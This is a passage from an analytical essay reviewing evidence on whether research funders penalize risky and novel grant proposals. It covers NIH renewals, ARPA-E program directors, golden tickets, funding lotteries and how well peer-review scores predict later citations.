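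They did not have the renewal proposals, so they inferred risk from papers that credited the grant during the cycle just ending. They treated a grant as riskier if its papers included both hits and flops, if one of them was highly disruptive, if the investigator had moved away from earlier topics, or if the work combined keywords that no other grantee of the same panel combined. The table shows how far, in percentage points, renewal rates for the safest and riskiest tenths of grants differ from the rate for those in between.

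| Sign of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation gap between best and worst paper | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption score of the most disruptive paper | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Keyword pairs new to the investigator | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Keyword pairs not used by the panel's other grantees | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On all four measures, the advantage of very safe grants accounts for more of the gap than the disadvantage of very risky ones. On the disruption measure, it accounts for 80% of the gap. Choosing a bold project over an ordinary one would lower an investigator's chance of renewal by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points, while choosing an extremely safe one would raise it by 3 to 9. The most disruptive grants did better than those just below them. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers shrinks some of the gaps but doesn't remove them.

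#### Can results reveal how risky a project was?

Azoulay and Greenblatt have since rewritten their abstract, which now defines risk taking as an investigator's choice beforehand to work on something with a wider or less well understood range of outcomes than the alternatives. The main findings are the same, but the wording about novel research is slightly more cautious. Azoulay's March 2026 CV lists the study as a working paper with revisions requested.

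The new definition is clearer, but results are an unreliable guide to how much risk a laboratory chose to take. If a laboratory takes on two risky projects, each equally likely to produce a paper at the 95th citation percentile or the 5th, then half the time both papers will land at the same percentile. The gap between best and worst will be zero, and the grant will look safe. Another laboratory may plan two routine studies, botch one, and appear to have taken a risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt also have to assume that a grant that was risky in one cycle would have stayed risky in the next.

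Random mistakes of this kind would usually make a real penalty look smaller than it is. More seriously, panels may have been reacting to the results. Renewal panels look at progress, and a grant that produced some poor papers has made less of it. Declining to renew that grant penalizes failure, which is different from refusing to fund risky work in advance. Scientists who see this happen may still decide to avoid risk.

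Winning a renewal could also lower the disruption score of an investigator's earlier work, because the investigator will probably then write more follow-up papers that cite that work along with its references.

Investigators who change topics may not want a renewal. Someone who has moved from kidney disease to immunology might apply for a new grant in immunology and let the old one lapse. Azoulay and Greenblatt count this as a grant that NIH did not renew. They found a similar penalty for grants whose original proposals already departed from the investigator's earlier work. This suggests that panels weren't just penalizing investigators for straying from their proposals, but it doesn't show how many investigators had moved to other grants.

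They argue that most investigators seek renewal, because the 35.9% of grants in their sample for 2015 that won renewal is close to the 34.5% of renewal applications that NIH funded that year. But applicants who fail can try again. If everyone who applied had two attempts, each with a 34.5% chance, 57% would succeed. A renewal rate of 35.9% would then mean that only 63% of investigators had applied.

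Some of the study's other limits probably lead it to understate the penalty. It leaves out grants that produced no papers, which must include many of the worst failures. It also covers only projects that had already won funding once, so the boldest may be missing. Azoulay and Greenblatt calculate that unmeasured factors could explain away the results only if they were more closely tied to risk than the measured ones. This is reassuring about ordinary differences between investigators, but less so about the content of the renewal proposal, which none of their measures captures.

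The penalty was generally larger for investigators on their first R01 and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although the estimates for members are imprecise. Azoulay and Greenblatt see this as a sign that panels penalize risk too heavily. They argue that funders should tolerate more risk when little is known about a person or a field, because they can learn more from the project. A panel might reply that one failure by a famous scientist was probably bad luck, while a newcomer's failure is harder to interpret.

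### Why NIH renews novel grants more often

The more novel a grant's research was, the more likely NIH was to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs in a grant's papers that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the past three years. The advantage for novel grants was about as large as the disadvantage for risky ones, and controlling for novelty barely changed the penalty for risk. The four risk measures therefore capture something other than novelty in this sense.

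The result seems to contradict both the novelty penalties at other funders and Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding about the newest ideas at NIH. All of these findings could be true if panels held novel proposals to a higher standard in the first application. The few that won funding would then be better than average, so more of them would earn a renewal.

The measure may also count fashionable work as novel, because other scientists could have introduced a keyword pair up to three years before the grantee used it. A laboratory that quickly joined a popular new topic would score as novel without having had an original idea, and reviewers would have plenty of reasons to like its work.

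A third explanation is timing. Reviewers of a first application see only a proposal, while renewal panels can read papers in which the new combination has already worked. Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts that reviewers will be kinder to surprising research once they know the result. Journals provide another test of this, since their reviewers see results. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Editors also favored novel manuscripts when the reviewers' recommendations were the same, so their decisions added to novelty's advantage. At Novo Nordisk, by contrast, novel proposals fared worse in the final decision than in review.

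The journal study is good evidence against the idea that scientists always dislike novelty, but weaker evidence about how grant panels treat it. Authors don't submit projects that failed, so journal editors see novel work after most of the risk has gone, and rejection by a journal usually only delays a good paper. The study also measures novelty by unusual pairs of cited journals, whereas the ERC study uses pairs that nobody had cited together before. Novelty could therefore hurt a project's chances of funding but help its results get published, though no study has yet followed the same projects through both stages with a single measure.

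### Proposals drafted with AI

In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) reported that AI-drafted NIH proposals are less distinctive and better funded. They obtained every proposal that researchers at two large US universities sent to NIH and NSF for projects starting between 2021 and 2025, whether funded, rejected or pending. They combined these with the public summaries of all grants the two agencies awarded in the same period.

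To detect AI use, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite summaries from 2021 and compared its word choice with that of the originals. They used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in a later summary a language model had written or revised. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Individual summaries formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at around 10–15% of sentences. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's output may miss some text from newer models, so actual use could be higher.

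Qian and colleagues measured a summary's distinctiveness as its distance, in an embedding model, from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each investigator's proposals with one another. An increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and 4 among NIH awards. Distinctiveness also tended to fall with AI use among the confidential submissions. For NIH submissions, the same increase in AI use was associated with about a 4 percentage point higher chance of funding. The researchers found no significant difference in funding at NSF.

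To test whether AI could make proposals look alike just by smoothing out their language, Qian and colleagues measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 summaries before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The averages hardly differed, so the later proposals seem to have become more similar in content. Either the tools steered scientists toward familiar topics, or scientists used them more when writing about such topics. Qian and colleagues can't determine which from their data, and they present the results as correlations.

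The numbers don't support the conclusion that NIH rewards AI-drafted proposals because they are conventional. Suppose that submissions became less distinctive by about as much as awards did. For that shift of 4 percentile points to raise the chance of funding by 4 percentage points, each percentile would have to add a full percentage point. The least distinctive proposals would then be almost 100 percentage points more likely to win than the most distinctive, which is impossible at an agency that rejects most applications. If distinctiveness mattered about as much as novelty did at Novo Nordisk, where the more novel proposals were at most 2 percentage points less likely to be funded, the shift would add only about a sixth of a percentage point.

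Most of the advantage must have another source. AI may have made the writing clearer, or investigators may have used it more on proposals that were stronger for other reasons, such as resubmissions that answered reviewers' earlier complaints. NSF proposals with more AI involvement were also less distinctive but had no measurable advantage, another reason to doubt that similarity explains the NIH result.

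Distinctiveness in this study also differs from novelty, since a proposal can be unlike last year's grants just because its topic is old and out of favor. The results don't show that reviewers have become more conservative, because the range of ideas may narrow before review if many applicants use similar AI tools. In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. That rule might discourage some of this use, but most of the proposals with signs of AI in the study had only a modest share of AI-altered sentences.

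## When one person decides instead of a panel

The funders discussed so far combine several people's judgments, so their records don't show what one person would have chosen. At the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, outside experts score every full proposal, but a single program director decides how much the scores count. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with those that a ranking by score would have produced.

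Congress modeled ARPA-E on DARPA, the US military's research agency. ARPA-E's program directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms. Each one designs a program around a technical target, such as a much cheaper battery for electric cars, and the agency publishes a call for proposals. Usually two to four outside reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, on impact, technical merit, the team and the management plan. Applicants can reply to criticism. The program director then recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees, so an agency can hold a public call without having a committee choose the projects.

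### How directors used their freedom

Goldstein and Kearney examined the scores of 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. They worked out which proposals would have won if each program had funded the same number strictly by average score. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been selected this way.

The directors still took the reviewers' scores into account. If they had ignored the scores, about 69% of the funded projects would have been below the cut. A proposal with an average score one point higher was 19 percentage points more likely to be funded. Under a strict ranking by score, the difference would have been 47 percentage points.

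Directors also tended to favor proposals that divided reviewers. Among proposals with the same average score, one standard deviation more disagreement was associated with about a 6 percentage point higher chance of selection, compared with about 17 points for one standard deviation in the average score. Disagreement therefore counted about a third as much as the average, compared with a tenth among the scientists surveyed by Carson and colleagues. The ARPA-E estimate for disagreement is shaky because it loses statistical significance when proposals with only two reviews are excluded.

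The directors seem to have looked for proposals with a strong supporter. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, one more point on the highest raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest made no clear difference. A single hostile review did not rule out a proposal, though it might have on a panel that looks for agreement. Part of the highest score's effect reflects general approval, since the effect falls to about 6 percentage points after adjusting for the middle score.

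A proposal that one reviewer in three called "creative" was also about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected than a proposal with the same average score. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that discretion let the agency fund more creative ideas. But they tested 15 words, which makes a chance finding more likely, and only 2% of reviews used "creative." Reviewers used "novel" about ten times as often, with no clear effect on the directors' choices. The study is better evidence that one person will tolerate disagreement than that one person will favor novelty.

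The reviewers were less conservative than critics usually claim. Those who called a proposal "risky" gave it higher scores on average, and those who called it "novel" scored it about the same as other reviewers did. ARPA-E asks for high-risk ideas in its funding calls, so reviewers may have meant "risky" as a compliment. A panel at ARPA-E might have been bolder than one at NIH.

### Results of the projects that reviewers ranked low

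To see whether overruling the reviewers did any harm, Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. Three quarters had led to at least one of these. Projects below the cut by average score were about 6 percentage points less likely than the others to have a publication, and about 3 points more likely to have a patent application or commercial progress. None of these differences is statistically significant.

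They are also too imprecise to show that the two groups did equally well. For patent applications, the plausible range is from 20 points worse to 25 points better. One of the other comparisons went against the directors. Projects that would have missed the cut if ranked by their lowest score were 14 points less likely to have a patent application.

Even truly equal results would have two possible explanations. The directors may have known something that made up for the low scores, or perhaps neither the scores nor the directors could predict which projects would produce a paper or a patent within a few years. The outcomes of highly rated proposals that the directors turned down would help to settle this, but Goldstein and Kearney had no data on them. If those projects would have done much better than the ones the directors chose, the directors' freedom led to worse results.

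The study can't show long-run success either. The oldest projects had started only six years before the data end, and ARPA-E exists to transform the energy system, which takes decades. Goldstein and Kearney expect the directors' choices to have more varied results in the long run, and a few large successes could pay for many failures. That is a reasonable hope, but their data don't test it. (Kearney also invests for a venture firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, as the paper discloses.)

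ARPA-E differs from a panel in other ways besides having one person decide. Its directors can't stay for a whole career, so they gain little from a long record of safe choices, and staff described a culture that pushes directors to take risks. Directors also see the whole program. The battery program, for example, backed new electrode materials, new manufacturing methods and designs without lithium, so that one failure would not ruin it.

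### Discretion that staff left unused

NSF gave its staff even more freedom but much less encouragement. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research program (SGER) let any program officer fund a short project without outside review. The program followed the sort of early grant that had paid for Halzen's first study of the polar ice. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) reports that staff made 4,972 awards worth $284 million. They could spend up to 5% of the agency's funds this way, but a 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6%.

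Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward staff for taking risks. The pattern continued under the program's successor for exploratory work, EAGER. In 2014, NSF was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted on EAGER, and in 2021 it made the fewest EAGER awards since the program's full launch. The Good Science Project, which collected these figures, cites a report in *Science* that many program officers were uncomfortable funding research without outside reviewers.

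This discomfort makes sense if people fear blame. A panelist shares responsibility for a failed project with the rest of the panel, and an official who follows the panel's advice can cite that advice if the project fails. An official who skips review has nobody else to blame, so removing the panel can make the official more cautious unless the employer makes clear that it expects failures.

Workload may be part of the explanation. Staff made about 300 of these awards a year, averaging less than $60,000 each. To spend 5% of the budget on grants of that size, they would have had to make about 2,600 a year, usually after talking with each applicant. The 5% was also a limit, not a target, so spending less doesn't prove that staff missed good projects.

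The grants they did make seem to have gone well. Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of them to transformative results, compared with the roughly 3% that a National Academies report suggested for high-risk research. One went to the biologist Gene Robinson, who suspected that changes in gene activity in the brain alter how honeybees behave in the colony. He had no experiments to cite, and he believed funders of genome research did not consider the honeybee a suitable animal. His work became one of the foundations of sociogenomics, the study of how genes and social behavior are connected.

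But the evaluation had no comparison group, and it relied partly on grantees and NSF staff to say which projects had been transformative. Wagner and Alexander treat the high success rate as a sign that staff were still choosing fairly safe projects, though a generous definition of "transformative" would produce the same figure.

Many of the grants may also have gone to work that a panel would have accepted. Only about a quarter of grantees said they applied largely because they expected reviewers to find the idea too risky, new, controversial or contrary to accepted views. The others may have wanted a quick decision or a shorter application.

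The program's clearest benefit may have been to prepare ideas for panels. Two thirds of the grantees who answered the survey had used their results in a regular proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding, while fewer than about 26% of NSF's reviewed proposals succeeded in 2005. An NSF officer had already picked these researchers, so they would probably have done better than average anyway. Still, the figures suggest that panels will support an unusual idea once someone else has paid for the first test. One person could fund many cheap tests, and a panel could then decide which deserve a large grant.

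### Freedom after the award

Critics of panels often cite a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved further into new topics.

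The comparison between HHMI and NIH is evidence about how funders treat scientists after choosing them. HHMI supports scientists for several years, lets them change direction, and forgives early failures. NIH grants at the time were shorter and funded specific planned projects, and scientists whose projects failed had trouble getting renewals. Both organizations used expert panels to choose whom to fund, so comparing them can't show that one person chooses better than a panel. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, by Haining Wang, likewise treats the comparison as evidence for tolerating failure over a long period, not for changing how reviewers score proposals.

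HHMI also looks for exceptional scientists, and its experts may have seen promise that publication records don't capture. Some of the difference could come from selection, despite efforts to match the two groups. If the rest comes from patience, a funder could get the benefit while keeping its panels, and a lone grantmaker would miss it by awarding one-year grants and wanting results before renewing them.

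### One vote inside a panel

Golden tickets let one panel member fund a proposal alone. The best-known example is the Villum Experiment, which the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has run since 2017 for ideas that challenge accepted views. It offers up to 2 million kroner (about $300,000) for up to two years, and about 50 proposals win each year. According to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment*, three members of a 21-person international panel review each proposal without knowing who wrote it. Each panel member may cast one decisive vote, which puts a proposal at the top of the list for the foundation's board.

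These votes accounted for 31% of the grants in one round, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. But some of those proposals would have won anyway. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, notes that a reviewer who votes before seeing other people's opinions may waste the vote on a popular proposal. This is a particular risk at Villum, where reviewers do not deliberate, according to *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025). A reviewer who votes after a meeting knows which proposals need the vote, but may lose confidence on learning that everyone else dislikes the idea.

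Giving each reviewer only one ticket also limits the damage from overconfidence. A reviewer with fifteen proposals and one ticket has to set a high standard, which Bostrom and colleagues recommend for people who can act alone.

Nobody has yet shown that golden tickets lead to better research. A 2026 evaluation of the Villum Experiment by Bloch and colleagues used interviews and surveys to study how grantees perceived risk, but did not compare the results of ticket-funded projects with those of other projects. Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, found that grantees considered the conditions less intrusive than those of ordinary grants. The anonymous review or the freedom that the grant allows could explain this, so it is little evidence about the effect of letting one reviewer decide.

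Such evidence will take a long time to collect. Suppose reviewers use 16 tickets a year and half of them rescue a proposal that would have lost. If 20% of the rescued projects led to a major result, compared with 10% of ordinary ones, a study would need about 200 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Accumulating that many rescued projects would take 25 years. Several funders could collect the evidence faster by pooling their records, and NSF may soon have some to contribute. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials across the agency, as Wang reports. *Silicon Reviewers* proposes a faster method: training AI agents to imitate real panels and then testing tickets and lotteries on them. But simulated reviewers can't show how the funded research would turn out, so the results would still depend on past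 records.

### Is one reviewer's enthusiasm informative?

Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on papers rejected by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that publishes reviews and scores even for the papers it rejects. He took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, and imagined that the conference had room for 10% more papers each year. He chose the extra papers by several rules and compared their citations over about two years with those of papers drawn at random from the same rejected set.

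| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The papers with the best average scores ended up 7.75 percentile points (interval 4.35 to 11.09) above those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did no better than papers drawn at random. Wang concludes that funders should compare golden tickets with the simplest alternative, spending the same money on the proposals just below the funding line.

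The 7.75-point figure probably makes a real golden ticket look weaker than it is. Wang measured lone enthusiasm as the gap between a paper's two highest scores, after statistically removing the part that the average score could explain, so a paper got no credit for being well liked overall. This measure would also pass over the earlier example of a proposal with scores of 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4, because its two highest scores are equal, even though either reviewer who gave it a 10 might have used a ticket on it. A real reviewer would more likely use a ticket on whichever proposal she scored highest, and the highest single score did almost as well as the average.

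In another, more informative comparison, Wang paired papers from the same year with the same number of reviewers and the same average score. In each pair, one paper had at least one reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance, and the other had none. In the 698 pairs with citation data, the papers with a supporter ranked only 0.17 percentile points higher in citations, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8. If averaging threw away valuable information about a paper's supporters, those papers should have done clearly better.

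#### How well rejected papers stand in for grant proposals

Researchers can publish a rejected paper elsewhere, so Wang could see what happened to work that reviewers had turned down. But a project that is refused a grant often never happens, which is why Goldstein and Kearney could not follow the proposals that ARPA-E's directors rejected.

But a paper reports finished work, so everyone can see whether the method worked. A lone supporter of a proposal may know that a method will work when others doubt it, and this knowledge could be very valuable to a funder. Wang's test therefore leaves out information that golden tickets might capture.

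Using citations to measure a paper's quality is a bigger problem. An average score is in effect a poll of three to five people in the field, and a citation count is a later poll of many more. We should expect the two to agree, even if the field is wrong. A correct paper whose assumptions most researchers reject would probably get a low average score and few citations, and so would count in Wang's analysis as a paper that reviewers were right to reject. Two years is also a short time for novel work, which tends to collect citations slowly. And as Wang acknowledges, an average over hundreds of papers is weak evidence about rare breakthroughs.

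Missing data are less worrying. Wang could not find citation records for 30% of the rejected papers, but the ranking by average score stayed well ahead under three different assumptions about those papers.

The study also used scores to guess where reviewers would have used a ticket. A reviewer at ICLR gives up nothing by giving a high score, but using the year's only ticket rules out every other candidate. With a real ticket, reviewers might choose more carefully or for reasons that their scores don't reflect.

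The results from ICLR and ARPA-E seem to conflict, which may be partly because ARPA-E's directors had more information than the scores. Wang's formula picked papers by the pattern of their scores, which turned out to be uninformative. ARPA-E's directors tended to pick proposals with a similar pattern, but they could also read the proposals, the reviewers' reasons and the applicants' replies. If individual discretion has an advantage, it probably comes from that extra knowledge, which a funder would not get by automatically rewarding disagreement.

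### Drawing lots among good proposals

A partial lottery also weakens the panel's control over the final choice, but it doesn't give that control to anyone else. Reviewers first remove the weak proposals, and the funder then draws at random from the rest. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) distinguish three versions in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties at the funding line. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has let a jury choose some winners and drawn others from the remaining good proposals. In one of its programs, New Zealand's Health Research Council draws all the winners from the proposals that pass review.

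Whether a draw helps novel proposals depends on where the funder sets the threshold for entering it. With a threshold of 7, the earlier reviewer who discounts her impressions of novel work would accept 13% of conventional proposals and 8% of equally good novel ones. If she instead accepted every proposal she estimated to be above the average of 5, half of each group would pass, and both would have the same chance in the draw.

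Treating novel and conventional proposals equally lowers the average quality of what she funds. Assuming equal numbers of each, the average is about 7.8 under the strict line and 6.3 under a random draw from everything above 5. If she also takes points off every novel proposal because she dislikes novelty, fewer of them will reach the draw, and the lottery can't help the ones already excluded.

Feliciani and his co-authors found a similar trade-off when they simulated panels that make random errors and are biased against some applicants. Funding decisions became less biased as chance played a larger role, but they matched the panel's considered judgment less well. Breaking ties at random had little effect on either the bias or the match. When a jury picked some winners directly and the rest were drawn by lot, the system behaved much like ordinary review if 10% of winners were drawn, and much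 like a lottery among all acceptable proposals if 90% were.

In the simulations, a correct decision is the one the panel would make with unlimited time and knowledge. If the panel would still prefer conventional work under those conditions, that preference counts as correct. The trade-off is therefore real only to the extent that the panel's considered judgment serves the funder's goals.

The Volkswagen Foundation tried a partial lottery in *Experiment!*, its program for daring ideas. The jury read anonymous proposals, rejected the poor ones and chose the most convincing. The other good proposals then entered a draw, as *To fund or not to fund?* describes. According to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, the jury's favorites and the lottery winners did not differ on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. The program as a whole also supported more women and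 early-career researchers. The similar results for the two groups suggest that the jury gained little by ranking the good proposals, at least on these measures. But counting publications would not show whether one group produced more breakthroughs, which were the program's aim.

In a simple lottery, every proposal above the threshold has the same chance, so an outstanding one can lose to one that barely passed. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a funder should never support a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. Direct selection by a jury avoids the worst of these cases, but it gives the panel's preferences more influence again.

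Applicants' opinions of random selection depend partly on their own results. In New Zealand, it was acceptable to 78% of those who had won one of these grants, compared with 44% of those the panel had turned down (*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*).

The Novo Nordisk Foundation could test more directly whether lotteries help novel research. Its panel meetings slightly lowered novel proposals' chances at a given score. It has since announced a three-year trial in which a committee picks some winners and a draw picks others, in programs that make up about 10% of its research project funding (Mesa, in *Q&A*). If the committees cause the penalty, the proposals picked by the draw should be more novel on average than similarly scored proposals picked by the committees.

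## Whether the work reviewers mark down would have paid off

A novelty penalty is a mistake only if the proposals rejected because of it would have served the funder at least as well as the ones funded instead. Nobody can carry out both sets of projects to compare them, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers look at how novel papers fare after publication, and others check whether grants with better review scores produce better results. A few have studied projects that NIH could fund only because it unexpectedly received extra money.

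### How novel papers fare

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed the research articles of 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They called a paper highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field for citing pairs of journals that had never been cited together before. Their summary for VoxEU covers 1,056,936 articles and 14 years of citations. The citation counts of highly novel papers varied 15% more than those of papers with no new pairs, and highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field. If a paper with no new pairs had a 1% chance of reaching that group, a highly novel one had about a 1.4% chance. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, novel papers also got more citations on average, although they were more likely to get few or none.

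Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be hits in their first two years or so, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. The advantage came from citations in other fields, and novel papers were no more likely than others to be hits in their own field.

This measure of novelty matched experts' judgments poorly, so its results need support from other measures. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a measure by Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), who searched titles and abstracts for new words and new combinations of phrases. It identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than measures based on cited journals did. Papers that introduced new ideas again attracted more citations.

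But papers that are unusual throughout are not the most likely to be highly cited. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, sorted 17.9 million papers by how conventional their typical pair of cited journals was, and by whether their least conventional pairs were rarer than chance would predict. For papers published from 1990 to 2000, the table shows how many were among the most-cited 5% after eight years.

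| Typical pairs of cited journals | Some unusual pairs | Share among the most-cited 5% |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional | Yes | 9.1% |
| More conventional | No | 5.8% |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.3% |
| Less conventional | No | 2.1% |

The most successful papers added a few unusual combinations to a very familiar base, and only about 7% of papers did this. The Harvard reviewers' scores followed a similar pattern, rising with novelty at first and falling for the most novel fifth of proposals, so those reviewers may have had a reasonable sense of what succeeds. But papers with unusual combinations and a less conventional base still did about as well as thoroughly conventional ones, which gives no reason to penalize them heavily.

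### The missing failures

These studies leave out projects that never led to a paper, and bold projects probably end that way more often. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) calculates how much this could matter. It uses the chemicals tagged in about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to classify research as repeating known relationships between chemicals, proposing new relationships, or making a "jump" to a chemical not studied before. Papers that only repeated known relationships received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new relationship and 12.90 for those with a jump.

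A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should multiply these averages by the chance of getting a paper at all. The jump is the better choice only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{jump}}}{p_{\text{repeat}}} > \frac{8.38}{12.90} \approx 0.65.$$

If 90% of conventional projects lead to a paper, at least 58% of jumps must do so to be worth the risk in citations. Foster and colleagues think the real success rate is lower and conclude that bold work doesn't earn enough citations to justify its risk. But they could not observe failed projects, so this conclusion rests on their judgment of an unknown success rate.

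The same calculation works for hits. If a funder cares only about the most-cited 1% of papers, and published novel papers are 1.4 times as likely to be among them, then novel projects do at least as well as conventional ones if they reach publication at least 71% as often. With either set of results, the decision therefore depends on how often novel projects fail to reach publication, which nobody has measured.

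Foster and colleagues also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. This fits the idea that great success requires taking risks, but it doesn't show how often those risks succeed, because lists of prizewinners leave out the scientists who took risks and failed.

### When scientists change topic

The impact of new research falls steeply as scientists move further from their earlier work, according to a 2025 study by Hill and colleagues that Franzoni and Veugelers cite. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty, and it seems to have grown over time. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but thinks that the study may have missed some benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards could explain part of the result.

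Reviewers who doubt a newcomer to their field therefore have some evidence on their side. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that doctoral students who had switched fields were less likely to graduate than their classmates and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations. If admissions committees had held them to an unfairly high standard, those admitted should have done better than their classmates. The comparison isn't decisive, since a department may also give less support to students from other fields after admitting them.

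The pivot penalty has little bearing on novel ideas from people who stay in their own field, such as a cancer researcher with a very new idea about cancer.

### How well review scores predict results

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether NIH scores predict results, in a paper that Science in the Classroom reprinted with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?*. They studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) predicted 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

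Scores predicted exceptional papers even better. The same difference in score was associated with 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% and 22% fewer among the most-cited 0.1%. This is good evidence against the claim that reviewers reward only dull, reliable work.

Studies of grants from NIH's heart institute seem to contradict this. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer and colleagues (2015) examined 6,873 grants and the 62,468 resulting articles, and checked which grants had produced an article among the most-cited 10% on its topic. If we compare a grant that did with one that did not, the successful grant had the better review score only 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They found no link between scores and the number of such articles per million dollars. An earlier study of 1,492 of the institute's grants, cited in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden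 ticket*, also found no consistent relationship between scores and citations.

The two sets of results are closer than they look. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop from the average is about 44 citations, or

$$\frac{0.15 \times 291}{574} \approx 0.08$$

standard deviations. Such a weak relationship is easy to detect in 137,215 grants, but it would hardly help anyone guess which of two grants will do better. NIH scores contain real information about later citations, and not much of it.

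Scores are also most informative near the top. Li and Agha found that grants scored near the very top produced an average of 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants ten percentile points lower, about as many as the average grant produced in total. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, a ten-point difference predicted only 0.0004 more. Reviewers can apparently recognize a few outstanding proposals, but their scores barely predict exceptional papers in the range where many funding decisions fall.

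### Why funded grants can't settle the question

Funders observe scores for every proposal but results mainly for the ones they fund. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), whose argument *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* sets out, conclude that a correlation among funded grants is not a valid test of how well scores predict. One reason is that the grants' scores are all fairly similar. Suppose scores and eventual results have a correlation of *r* = 0.4 among all applicants, both follow bell curves, and the funder supports the top 20%. The scores of the winners then have only *k* = 0.47 times the original standard deviation, and the correlation among them is

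$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}} \approx 0.20.$$

The scores would look half as informative as they really are. The heart institute's results may therefore underestimate its reviewers.

Studying only funded grants can also hide reviewers' mistakes. Li and Agha acknowledge that they can't directly check whether NIH rejects high-potential work, but they consider it unlikely because better scores go with higher impact among funded grants. The same pattern would appear if reviewers judged conventional proposals well but badly underrated novel ones. Few novel proposals would win, so nearly all the funded grants would be conventional, and scores would predict their results well.

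A more informative test would compare novel and conventional grants that received the same score. If reviewers mark novel proposals down unfairly, the novel grants should turn out better. Li and Agha did not measure novelty, so their results can't show whether this happens. Even this test would miss ideas that scored too low to be funded.

### Projects funded with stimulus money

In 2009 NIH received $10.4 billion from the US economic stimulus program, to spend within two years. It used some of this to fund proposals that reviewers had rated well but had fallen below the funding line. Researchers could then see results from projects that NIH would normally have turned down.

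At the heart institute, Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met the line. The below-line grants were shorter and smaller, but their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others. People sometimes take this to mean that the funding line is arbitrary. The study is too small to show that. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about

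$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{165}+\frac{1}{458}} \approx 0.18$$

standard deviations, more than twice the difference that Li and Agha's results would lead us to expect for a score ten percentile points worse.

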